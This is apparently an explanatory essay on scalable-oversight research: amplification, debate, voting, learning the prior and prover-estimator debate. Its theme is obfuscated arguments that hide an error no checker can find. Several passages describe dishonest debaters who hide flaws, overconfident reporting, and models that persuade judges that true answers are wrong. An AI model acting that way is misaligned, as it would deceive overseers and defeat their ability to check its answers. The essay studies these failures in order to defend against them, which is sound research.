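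The proposal also depends on Christiano's assumption that a copy is occasionally bad, whatever the question, and that the other copies are fine. He treated a model that always fails on certain questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. Voting makes wrong answers to such questions more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority of three gives that answer 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%.

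### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates voting on small steps using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

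For each move, a program made a separate series of calls to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every call supplied the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one. The model had to reply with a move and the resulting position. Each reply counted as a vote, and the program repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. It threw away badly formatted replies and any longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words), because it was more likely that the model's reasoning had gone wrong in those replies.

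If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the first answer to lead by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model makes one error per thousand moves, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues observed for shorter replies. Without voting, its chance of completing the puzzle is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of an error at each step falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the puzzle rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks wouldn't need many more votes per step.

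The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. Most steps were settled in the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially after that. This is strong evidence that voting can control occasional errors over a very long chain of steps, even with a small model.

Voting could work here because the steps were small enough that the right answer came up often and no wrong answer was more likely. The experimenters supplied the strategy and the division into moves, and a patient child could check every move. They describe their experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, not finding one. In smaller trials, the model also proposed and voted on ways to split multiplication problems. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication also has short, checkable steps, so these trials didn't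 test what happens when a split that wins the vote contains a question the model can't answer.

Step 10,241 came closer to failing. It took 18 votes because the model repeatedly misread one peg. The position listed the disks from bottom to top, and the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, which was disk 2. Two of the three competing answers contained this mistake and the same illegal move. They differed only in where they wrote the moved disk in the new position. The right answer eventually won, and extra votes afterwards increased its lead.

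In a preliminary test by Meyerson and colleagues on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both of two separate runs. But in the full experiment, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, especially when the program accepted long replies or repaired badly formatted ones. A single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task, even if the average error rate is low.

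### Copies that are wrong together

An obfuscated decomposition contains such a step by design or by bad luck. Suppose the factor of N is in range 517 and the person asks a hundred copies of the model whether that range contains a factor. All of them answer "no". The program would accept this wrong answer after three votes under the rule from the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

The voting formula would not reveal this problem if someone used the model's average accuracy as p. The model is right about 1,023 of the 1,024 ranges. With that value of p and a lead of three votes, the predicted chance of an error anywhere in the split is about one in a million, although the actual chance is 100%. The formula assumes that every question has the same p, but here p is 1 for 1,023 questions and 0 for the one that matters.

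*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that, in general, as one model votes more times on each question, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right. Voting can therefore remove occasional errors on questions the model usually gets right, but it can't add knowledge the model lacks. For the ranges, that share is 99.9%, the same as a single copy's accuracy.

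Partly correlated errors also make a majority vote less reliable. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is ρ, N voters are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With perfect correlation, the group does no better than one voter. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above five. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of correlated errors, the majority's error rate stops falling at a fixed level as voters are added.

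Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

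For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so the knowledge was usually somewhere in the group, and someone could have looked up the law. The ranges are harder because no model can identify which one contains the factor, and models from different developers would give the same wrong answer for the same good reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording questions to make errors less alike, so that the results come closer to the model's true ability. That would help with a misread peg, but the model's true ability to find a factor of N is practically zero.

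Voting doesn't make the wrong answer for range 517 visible, either. At step 10,241 the model's answers disagreed, so anyone watching could have seen that the step was difficult. For range 517 the replies are short, well formatted and unanimous, just as they are for the 1,023 ranges where "no" is correct.

Repetition helps when each attempt brings new evidence. The Miller–Rabin test picks a random number and uses it to look for a sign that N is composite. If N is composite, one attempt fails to detect it at most a quarter of the time, whatever N is. Each attempt uses a fresh random number, so the attempts are independent, and the chance that twenty of them all fail is less than one in a trillion. Asking twenty copies of a model about range 517, however, gives no more evidence than asking one.

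The person could apply the same idea to whole decompositions by splitting the question in several unrelated ways and comparing the conclusions. For N, a split into squarings would contradict the split into ranges. But comparing them makes the answer robust only if most of the splits are good and their errors are independent. If the splits come from people who all learned to look for factors, or from a model that imitates them, most may be versions of the same search, and the majority answer will be that N is prime.

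## Finding the sub-questions a model cannot answer

Rohin Shah guessed in 2021 that robustness techniques, which make a system work on unusual or hostile inputs, might be enough to deal with obfuscated decompositions. He was unsure and named no technique.

Several ordinary techniques could in principle reveal a sub-question that the model can't answer. A good test case is range 517, which contains a factor of the 600-digit number N, although the model always answers that it doesn't.

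### Letting the model say "I don't know"

The simplest change is to let the model answer "I don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". If the replies to the sub-questions don't settle the question, the person passes "I don't know" up the tree.

Brown-Cohen and Irving formalize such replies in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* using two oracles, devices that answer a question in a single step. H answers as a person would, and D as a trained model would. Each returns 1 for yes, 0 for no, or ⊥ for "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, so whenever D returns ⊥, H does too. D can also answer some questions for which H returns ⊥, but people can check those answers only by working through a longer series of steps that they can judge.

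Suppose a task takes t calls to D, and a person would need t steps to check each call, so checking everything takes t × t steps. In a debate that follows one path, debater A writes down the t calls, debater B picks one that looks wrong, and A writes out the t steps behind it. If t is 1,000, A writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With k levels of splitting, the debate takes about k × t steps instead of tᵏ.

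The saving depends on B picking the right call. If D returns ⊥ for every call, A can fill in "yes" and "no" so that exactly one answer is wrong, and B can't tell which. B would have to check all 1,000 calls, which takes a million steps again. In this model, A obfuscates by giving definite answers to calls it can't answer. Amplification by imitation gives the model no incentive to do this, so honest "I don't know" replies might be easier to get there than in debate.

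For N, the person would receive 1,024 replies of "I don't know" and write down "I don't know". The wrong answer would no longer enter the training data, but distillation would train the model to say "I don't know" when asked whether N is prime, a question it could answer before the round.

With the earlier training set of 1,000 large primes and 1,000 products, the person still gets the right answer for the primes but no answer for the products, so the next model has only 1,000 correct answers to learn from. This is much better than calling every product prime, but the method gives up completeness to stay sound.

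Gaps also compound up the tree, as errors do. If every question needs all 20 of its sub-answers and the model doesn't know 1% of those at the bottom, only about 2% of the questions two levels up get an answer. Some questions can be answered despite gaps. For example, one "yes" is enough to establish that some hotel in a town has a free room, even if every other reply is "I don't know".

The oracle D returns ⊥ exactly when it doesn't know, whereas a language model has degrees of confidence. It is 99.9% confident that range 517 contains no factor, so a rule such as "say 'I don't know' below 95%" would make no difference. Developers could instead penalise mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs W points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − (1 − p)W points for answering, which is more than zero when

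p > W / (W + 1)

The model's "no" for each range is right with probability 1,023/1,024, so it will answer "I don't know" only if W is more than 1,023. If the person uses a million ranges, W has to be about a million. The right threshold depends on how many answers the person relies on together. To keep the risk of any mistake in 1,024 answers below 5%, they could require 99.995% confidence in each one. Hardly any everyday question would meet that threshold. The price of four train tickets to the coast wouldn't, because timetables and fares change too often.

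Good calibration doesn't solve this. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Here the model is 99.9% confident in its answer about each range and is right 99.9% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. A model can therefore score well on a calibration test without having any information about where the factor is. The useful warning would be that one of the 1,024 answers must be wrong, which a confidence level for a single answer can't express.

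Training a model to report honest confidence also takes care. Barnes and Christiano noticed that if the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater will look better 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore encourage overconfidence. They instead used a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that reporting the honest probability scores best on average, but someone has to know the right answer to compute the score.

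### Comparing answers reached in different ways

A person could also collect several answers to the same question and look for disagreement. The easiest additional answer to get is the model's direct answer, although, as with N, a disagreement doesn't show which answer to believe.

To see how much such a warning is worth, suppose that on hard yes-or-no questions the direct answer is right 60% of the time and the assembled answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Out of 100 questions, we would expect:

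| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assembled answer right** | 48 | 32 |
| **Assembled answer wrong** | 12 | 8 |

The model's answer and the amplified answer differ on 44 questions. Amplification improved the answer on 32 of them and made it worse on 12. Any obfuscated splits found by this comparison are among the 12, but disagreement alone doesn't distinguish them from the 32 improvements.

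If developers threw out all 44 questions, training on the rest would teach the model almost nothing, because developers would have kept only the answers it already gives directly. The assembled answers to the other 56 questions are right 86% of the time, compared with 80% before filtering, but filtering the training data this way would defeat the purpose of amplification. Developers can still use the comparison to decide which questions deserve an expert's time.

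Once distillation has taught the model that N is prime, its direct answer agrees with the answer built from the ranges, and the warning disappears. Developers would have to compare the two answers before each round of training or keep copies of older models. An old copy becomes a worse guide as training goes on, because the new model should disagree with it more and more often for good reasons.

A second decomposition avoids some of these difficulties. If the person also splits the primality question into repeated squarings, the result contradicts the one from the ranges. This can happen even if the model could not have given either answer beforehand. But the person must then choose between two long arguments in which nearly every step is right, as a judge in a debate would.

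The person could prefer the split whose sub-answers someone can verify. Anyone with a computer can repeat a squaring, but nobody can confirm that a range of 10²⁹⁶ numbers contains no factor, so the person can choose the squarings without having to find the false answer. This doesn't help when every available split depends on judgement. Two ways of comparing transit designs may both rely on guesses about how many people will ride the trains in twenty years, and if they disagree, the person can't verify either set of guesses.

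The model's confidence can sometimes show whether to believe the direct answer or the assembled one. The model is practically certain that N is composite but only 99.9% sure of each "no", and at least one of 1,024 such answers could easily be wrong. So the person should believe the direct answer. But if the direct answer is an intuition that the model holds with 90% confidence, and the assembled answer depends on ten sub-answers at 99% each, both have about a 90% chance of being right, and the model's confidence doesn't show which to believe.

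### Asking about a problem with a planted solution

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing whether a debater is guessing by giving it a new problem to which its opponent knows the answer. Suppose debater A has divided the possible factors of a number into intervals and claims to know that none contains a factor. Debater B picks two new primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy of A that has not seen the debate about the product. B knows the product's factors because it chose them.

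If the copy claims to know the answer, B can continue the debate on the new number and win by showing the factor. If the copy says it doesn't know, B has to go back to choosing a step from the original argument. For this method to work, B must be able to produce the new question together with its solution, and A must be unable to tell it from the questions that come up in real debates.

The essay discusses this test only for debate, but a person doing an amplification step could use it without an opponent. They choose two 300-digit primes, multiply them, and ask the model about the range that contains the smaller prime. The model answers "no". Because the person chose a case where the right answer is "yes", this one question shows that the model's "no" is worthless for finding factors. Finding a mistake with random ranges would have taken about a thousand questions on average, because the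 model's "no" is correct for nearly all of them.

A security team could hide a harmless test program on one of its 1,024 computers and ask the model whether anything is wrong with that machine. If the model finds 20 out of 20 such programs, its failure rate on such programs is probably below 14%. The team would need about 300 successes in a row to conclude that the rate is probably below 1%.

These figures apply only to intrusions like the planted ones, and a real intruder may hide better than the security team. Even in factoring, a planted problem can be easier than the real one. If the two planted primes are very close together, Fermat's factorization method finds them quickly, so the model might pass the test and still be unable to factor N.

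Planting is impossible for other problems, as Brown-Cohen and Irving show with two examples. Both use a cryptographic hash function h, which turns a string of bits into a shorter code. Computing the code is fast, but nobody knows a practical way to find a string that produces a given code.

- **Planting works:** given x and y, find w such that h(x, w) = y. The challenger picks x and w at random, computes y, and hands over x and y. Without seeing w, nobody can feasibly tell that y came from a hidden solution.
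- **Planting fails:** given x, find w such that h(x, w) = 0. The target is now fixed, so the challenger can't pick w first and let the target follow. They would have to find a solution by search, which is the very thing that nobody can do.

Factoring, like the first problem, allows planting because the challenger can choose the factors and accept whatever product results. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that this freedom to choose the output may be what matters.

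They also looked for a condition under which planting would always work. Many problems ask for something that passes a check, such as a route between two towns that is no longer than 100 kilometres. Suppose the opposite problem, finding a route longer than 100 kilometres, comes up about equally often. The challenger could then draw any route, measure it, and pose whichever problem the route solves. But the opposite problem can be much harder: short routes are easy to find, while nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a long route that never visits the same place twice. Brown-Cohen and Irving rejected the condition because it would force models to deal with problems that are too hard for any of them.

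A reader made the more basic objection that the fresh copy of A can say "I don't know" about the planted number while the original A still claims to know about the first number. One of the researchers replied that they would need an argument that the two problems are equally hard before repeated "I don't know" replies could count as evidence against A. They didn't know how to state such an assumption usefully, so they could not make this version of debate work.

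The objection is less serious for amplification by imitation, because the model isn't trained to win. If it outputs "I don't know" when asked about the planted number, the person has learned what they wanted to know. But for many ordinary sub-questions, the person has nothing to plant. They can't build a railway line and wait twenty years to see whether the model's estimate was right. They could ask about a line that opened in 2000, but the model's training data may include how many people used it.

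### Searching for failures and training on them

Shah's mention of robustness most naturally suggests adversarial training, in which developers or another model search for inputs that make a system fail. They add those inputs to the training data with the right answers, and repeat until failures are hard to find.

Christiano's related idea, security amplification, addresses questions on which a model always fails. His *universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly. For example, a clever argument might convince a person to sabotage the group they work with. Christiano proposes splitting each message into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

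He measures the complexity of a question Q by how unlikely it is to come up:

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

μ(Q) is the probability that someone without bad intentions would produce Q when asked for a random question. Sub-questions tend to be less complex than the questions they come from, because many different questions lead to the same sub-question. For example, "When did this happen?" is useful for studying both the causes of the Great Depression and the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 sub-questions, a sub-question is simpler than its parent as long as it leaves out about 5 bits of information about the parent.

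People can then search the simple questions for attacks. Christiano estimates that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people about 2 million. With a little effort they should find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so he thinks they could cover the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would be surprised if they found an attack that works on a careful person. He feels fairly safe relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ questions, but quite unsafe at 10³⁰.

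That search depends on testers recognising an attack, which they can do because the person starts to behave badly. Testers get no such sign from an obfuscated decomposition, because the person behaves well, the model gives sensible replies, and the answer looks reasonable.

Simplicity in Christiano's sense also doesn't protect against obfuscation. "Has anyone broken into this computer?" is among the most common questions a security team asks, but the model may still be unable to answer it. Splitting questions more finely can make matters worse. Christiano acknowledges that his method loses abilities that don't divide into parts, such as translation. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the translations get worse, and after enough rounds the system may know no French and only be able to suggest using a dictionary. He hopes that many such limited workers together could still learn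 whatever they need from outside sources.

Like the translator, the model can do the task only as a whole. It can detect an intrusion from the network's total traffic, but a method that breaks every question into smaller ones discards that ability and relies instead on questions about single machines, which the model can't answer.

A different difficulty with ordinary adversarial training is that it needs a correct label for each failure. Developers have this label for N if they made N themselves. They could then teach H′, the model that imitates how people split questions, to use squarings instead of ranges. This should help with all large numbers, not only N. It would also take little effort, since they can make as many numbers as they like.

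When nobody can check the assembled answers, the developers don't know which ones are wrong, so they can't reward a model for finding them. If they reward it for finding questions on which two decompositions give different answers, it will find many, but someone will still have to decide which decomposition was wrong. If they reward it whenever a judge agrees that an answer is wrong, it may learn to convince the judge that right answers are wrong, as the critics did in the mathematics debates of July 2026.

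Developers could train H′ on questions they can check and hope that the lesson carries over to the rest. But at least two lessons would fit that training equally well. H′ could learn to avoid all splits that include questions the model can't answer, or only the bad splits that developers can catch. It would behave the same way with either lesson until it met a question that developers couldn't check, where only the first would keep the answers correct.

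### Learning the prior

Several explanations can fit a model's training data equally well, and how the model generalises to new cases depends on which one it happens to learn. Christiano's proposal, called learning the prior or imitative generalisation, would let people choose the explanation. It is meant for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. A model can't justify such knowledge through a series of small steps.

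Barnes explains the procedure in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* using the example of classifying dog photographs. A company has one set of photographs labelled by breed and another without labels. Its workers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the labelled set is standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled set are on grass. An ordinary image classifier may learn to label a picture as a husky if it has many white pixels at the bottom. This rule works perfectly on the labelled photographs but fails on huskies standing on grass.

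Instead of training a classifier at once, the company looks for the best possible guidebook, z. It gives each candidate the score

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the guidebook before they look at the labelled photographs. P(y | x, z) is the probability that they would give label y to photograph x if they trusted the guidebook, and the sum covers all the labelled photographs. This is how Bayesian statistics combines a prior belief with evidence. The procedure then goes as follows:

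1. People judge the plausibility of some guidebooks and use them to label photographs. Two models learn to imitate these judgements, because people couldn't judge every candidate themselves.
2. A search looks for the guidebook with the highest score. As it reaches new kinds of guidebook, people judge some of those as well, and developers retrain the two models.
3. People use the winning guidebook to label some photographs from the second set.
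4. A further model learns from those labels and handles the remaining photographs.

Suppose people assign a prior probability of one in a hundred to a guidebook that describes huskies as large, fluffy and wolf-like, and one in a million to a guidebook that identifies them by snow. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the first is still 10,000 times more probable after the labels are taken into account. The second could overtake it only by fitting the labels more than 10,000 times better. People therefore decide how to extend the pattern to photographs taken on grass, and the models only imitate people on the kinds of material that people have already judged.

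Learning the prior could also help with obfuscated decompositions. Barnes told Filan that without it, a debater who relies on a rule of thumb, such as preferring arguments about energy to ones about forces, has to go back over all the examples each time the rule comes up. Learning the prior goes through them once and records the result in z, where people can look it up.

For amplification, z could be a handbook on how to split questions. Developers could make a correctly labeled set of large primes and products of large primes. A handbook that recommends searching for factors by range would lead people to label every product as a prime, so it would score very low, while one that describes the quick test would score well. A person who could think only of ranges would then read about the test and use it. This goes beyond what Barnes describes, but it would address the part of the problem caused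 by the person not knowing a better split.

The main difficulty is deciding what z should be. A text containing everything a large model knows would be too long for anyone to read. Barnes hopes that amplification or debate could help people use it, but that brings back some of the original risk, because a person who asks a model whether anything in z bears on their question depends on the model to find the relevant passage. This is easier than searching for a factor of N, because the model can read the text. Judging how plausible z is as a whole may be harder, since two rules that look sensible separately can be absurd together.

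Searching for a good text is also difficult. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments that reduce their errors, and text can't be changed that gradually. People could show how they would improve a guidebook, and a model could learn to imitate them. But some knowledge may be impossible to write down at a reasonable length. Barnes doubts that written instructions could convey what a model has learned about how proteins fold.

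She therefore considers making z a neural network with notes attached. The notes might label one neuron as a dog-ear detector and another as a husky detector. People could run the network without understanding every calculation, much as a blind person could classify photographs if reliable detectors reported ears, tails and fur. They would give a low prior to a network in which the snow detector alone activates the husky detector. If a note mislabeled a boat detector as an ear detector, people who relied on it would label dogs wrongly, and the score would fall.

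There is some evidence that people can learn from a network in this way. OpenAI's Microscope is a collection of images showing what individual neurons in several image classifiers respond to. Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about recognising dog breeds by exploring it. But dogs are an easy case, because people are good at seeing and already know what ears and tails are.

A network with notes also allows a useless solution. The handbook could contain only an instruction to copy whatever a certain large neural network outputs. This would fit all the labelled examples, but people would have no more reason to trust it on new questions than to trust the network itself. To rule it out, people must judge the instruction so implausible that a more informative handbook scores higher. Such a handbook must also exist, and the search must be able to find it.

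Barnes thought it plausible, though she wasn't confident, that amplification or debate, combined with learning the prior, would cover all the ways a model can know something. In *Imitative Generalisation* she calls learning the prior a research proposal more than an algorithm. When Barnes spoke to Filan in April 2021, Christiano was vaguely optimistic that some version would work, but neither he nor Barnes had one that seemed practical. They still needed a form of z that people could understand and that developers could optimise about as easily as a large neural network.

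## Replacing sub-answers with probabilities: prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the hidden error. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits it into parts. The other, the estimator, only assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover earns points by showing that these probabilities are wrong, so a prover that has hidden an error in its own argument can gain from it only by finding it.

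They compare this with reviewing code. Spotting a bug by reading a long program is hard, but a reviewer can often tell roughly where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

### How a debate runs

Each debate starts from a yes-or-no question and works on one claim at a time.

1. The prover answers the question. The estimator gives a probability p that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits the claim into q parts, with a rule for combining their answers. It also says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
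3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over the parts, which means a probability for every combination of true and false. Two parts have four combinations, and eight parts have 256.
4. A computer draws one combination at random from this distribution and applies the rule. The result, v, is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
5. The prover picks one part. The estimator's overall probability for that part becomes the new p, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
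6. Once the claim is simple enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict supplies v and the debate ends.

In every round the prover earns s × (v − p), where s is +1 if it said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. If the estimator gives a claim 20% and then gives the parts probabilities that imply 70%, a prover that said "too low" earns 0.5 on average. The draws therefore test whether the estimator is consistent from one round to the next, and the person's verdict tests its last probability directly. Later rounds carry more weight. The prover also gets a small opening reward if a draw from the estimator's first p agrees with its answer.

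### One compromised machine among 1,024

Suppose the total traffic on a company network shows that one of its 1,024 computers is sending out data, but neither model can tell which. A dishonest prover says that the network is secure and splits this claim into one claim per machine. A person can examine any one machine thoroughly, but not all of them.

In ordinary debate, the opponent has to choose a machine to challenge and picks the wrong one 99.9% of the time. The estimator avoids this choice by giving "the network is secure" a probability of 0 and treating exactly one machine as compromised, with each equally likely to be the one. Every draw from this distribution contains one compromised machine, which is consistent with the probability of 0, so the prover earns nothing in that round.

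The prover now has to pick a machine. The estimator's probability that it is clean is 1,023/1,024. If the prover says that this is too low, it earns 1/1,024 when the machine is clean and loses 1,023/1,024 when it isn't. On average it earns

(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0

If one of q parts has a hidden flaw, the estimator gives each part a 1/q chance of being false. The prover will nearly always pick a true part, where the estimator is off by only 1/q, and the rare loss from picking the false part cancels these small gains on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that if the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the estimator will be off by at most 1/q². Saying "too high" doesn't help the prover either, because it reverses the gains and losses and the average is still zero.

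### How far errors in the parts can spread

An estimator that can defeat a false argument by doubting each part slightly may also be able to defeat a true one. Whether it can depends on stability, which measures how much doubt about the main answer results from small doubts about the parts.

Let F be the rule for combining the answers, z* the correct answers to the parts, and z a draw from the estimator's joint distribution. The split has stability parameter ρ if, for every possible joint distribution,

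Pr[F(z) ≠ F(z*)] ≤ ρ × maxᵢ Pr[zᵢ ≠ zᵢ*]

In words, if no part is wrong with a probability of more than ε, the combined answer is wrong with a probability of at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (The smallest ρ that works has a name in the study of yes-or-no functions, fractional block sensitivity.)

Similarly, medical researchers who combine many studies into one estimate usually drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose eight sound studies support the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the conclusion survives the loss of any one study but not of two. If each study has a probability of at most ε of being flawed, the expected number of flawed studies is at most 8ε. The conclusion fails only when at least two are flawed, so it fails with a probability of at most 8ε/2 = 4ε. An estimator can reach this limit by dividing the studies into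 four pairs and giving each pair a probability ε of being flawed together, so the parameter is 4.

For a claim that needs all q of its parts, ρ is q. It is at most q because the probability that at least one part is false can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most qε. It can't be smaller, because the estimator's distribution could make exactly one part false, with each part equally likely to be the false one. Each part is then false with a probability of only 1/q, but the combined answer is certainly wrong. The estimator used this distribution for the 1,024 machines.

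A claim that follows from a majority of its parts has a parameter just under 2, no matter how many parts there are. The parameter also depends on which answers are correct. If machine 517 is compromised, "the network is not secure" has a parameter of 1, because only a mistake about that machine could overturn it.

### Why an honest prover can win

With d levels of splitting, the rules give the last round weight 1 and each earlier round 1/ρ times the weight of the round after it. The opening reward has weight 1/ρ^(d+1).

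In the drug example there is one split and ρ is 4, so the opening reward is 1/16 (0.0625), the consistency check has weight 1/4 and the person's verdict has weight 1. If the estimator gives the true answer, that the drug works, an honest prover receives only the opening reward.

Suppose the estimator gives the claim only 20%. This cuts the average opening reward to 0.0125, which saves the estimator 0.05. It now has two ways to go on:

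- It can stay consistent by giving an 80% chance that at least two studies are flawed. Then at least one study must have a 20% chance of being flawed. The prover picks that study, the person finds it sound, and the prover earns 0.2.
- It can admit that all eight studies are sound. The draw then comes out true, the prover has said that 20% was too low, and it earns 0.8 × 1/4, which is also 0.2.

Either way, the estimator loses 0.2 to avoid losing 0.05. The same calculation works over many levels. Unless it contradicts itself, the estimator can shrink its error by a factor of at most ρ from one level to the next, while the weight grows by a factor of ρ. The prover can therefore safely wait until the estimator contradicts itself or the person gives a verdict.

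### What the theorem guarantees

Let V be the prover's total reward. The main theorem has two halves. For completeness, an honest prover can ensure, whatever the estimator does, that

E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

This holds for questions where every split in the tree has a parameter of at most ρ and the prover can correctly answer every part that comes up. For soundness, whatever strategy the prover uses, there is an estimator for which

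E[V] ≤ Pr[the prover's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small allowance, and reducing it involves a tradeoff. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument or parts that anyone can answer.

Together, the two halves give the prover an incentive to be honest. A prover that is wrong on a share γ of questions earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η against a good estimator. If the conditions for completeness hold, it could have earned 1/ρ^(d+1) by telling the truth. Lying can earn more only if γ is smaller than ηρ^(d+1), so developers can make the share of wrong answers as small as they like by making η small enough.

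In amplification, a sub-question that the model can't answer may put a false answer into the training data. In prover-estimator debate, such a question means the honest prover is no longer guaranteed a reward, which makes the method less useful, but the estimator can still keep a dishonest prover from being rewarded for a false answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also point out that developers could use the prover's average reward to tell whether training has worked. A reward close to 1/ρ^(d+1) means that most of the prover's answers are right, and a clearly lower one means that training hasn't worked. This would be a useful warning that amplification lacks. But it requires a well-trained estimator, because a prover can also get a high reward by exploiting a bad one.

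Both players' rewards are averages over many questions. A single debate may reward a wrong answer, and the theorem doesn't show which debater was right about a particular question.

### What the estimator needs

The estimator needs probabilities whose mistakes the prover can't exploit, even when neither model can decide the parts. The proof starts with arbitrary probabilities. If the prover can tell answers drawn from these probabilities apart from the true answers, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove that advantage. This step repeats until no advantage larger than a chosen size δ is left. For q parts, the maximum number of adjustments is proportional to 2^q/δ², regardless of how hard the parts are.

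This is why the estimator can manage without factoring N or finding the compromised machine. Its probabilities don't have to be true, but only good enough that this prover can't tell them from the truth. The cost is still considerable. The estimator has to perform a number of steps that grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where n is the length of the question and each step may be a call to the prover. With three parts, 2^(3q) is 512. With eight it is about 17 million, and with 1,024 it has more than 900 digits. For the 1,024 machines, the right distribution is easy to state in one sentence, but the general construction has to allow for every possible pattern among the parts. Splits must therefore be small.

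The allowance η further increases the computation required. With ρ = 4 and four levels, an honest prover earns 1/1,024. To keep the share of wrong answers below 5%, η must be about 0.00005, so dividing by η² multiplies the computation by roughly 400 million. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained model might do far better.

The adjustment procedure also can't be run in practice, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. It proves that a good estimator of limited size exists without showing how to find one, so training would have to find it by other means. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, raised the possibility that such a result is too weak to matter in practice.

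Prover-estimator debate gives training a larger difference in reward to detect than ordinary debate does. In ordinary debate, an opponent that picks parts at random would expose a single flaw about once in q^d debates, where q is the number of parts at each level and d is the number of levels. With eight parts and ten levels, that is about once in a billion debates. In prover-estimator debate with a stability parameter ρ of 4, the difference in reward is about one in 4 million. If every part is necessary, ρ equals q and the advantage disappears.

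### Why some true arguments lose

Now suppose the network of 1,024 machines is secure, and an honest prover claims this. The prover splits the claim by machine, as before, in a debate with weights set for ρ = 4. The estimator can give "secure" a probability of 0 and again say that exactly one machine is compromised.

The prover gets no opening reward and nothing from the consistency check. When it then picks a machine and the person finds it clean, the prover gets 1/1,024, or about 0.001. It would have received 0.0625 if the estimator had given accurate probabilities. The estimator therefore does better by giving false probabilities, and it defeats the true argument with the same ones that correctly defeated the false argument.

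Setting ρ to 1,024 would restore the guarantee, but an honest prover would then receive a reward of less than one part in a million. The new rules, like the judge in ordinary debate, don't distinguish honest arguments of this kind from obfuscated ones. Neither kind receives a useful reward, which keeps soundness but gives up some completeness.

The honest prover could look for a more stable argument. If five independent monitors of the outgoing traffic found nothing, and the argument needed only a majority of them, the parameter would be 5/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument has a stable version, built with majority votes, if there is enough independent evidence for each human judgement. But the debate can't establish that the evidence is independent. Five monitors with the same faulty software could all miss the same intruder. Stability is needed only for usefulness, but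 when a prover obtains it this way, safety requires the evidence to be independent.

### The error in the first theorem

An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. According to the version of July 2026, the definition of stability caused it.

In the version of the protocol described in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the estimator gave probabilities for the parts one at a time, each conditional on the answers already drawn. The old definition considered only distributions in which every conditional probability was nearly right. It required the error in the combined answer to be smaller than the largest error in the parts, so ρ was less than 1.

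The drug studies show what this leaves out. Suppose the estimator assigns the first study a 10% chance of being flawed, and a 100% chance to each of the other seven if the first is flawed. Each study then has an overall 10% chance of being flawed, and so does the conclusion, so the error does not shrink between the studies and the conclusion. The old definition ignored this distribution because the second study's probability of being flawed, given that the first is, is 100% when it should be 0. But a prover that challenges the second study reaches that large error only a tenth of the time.

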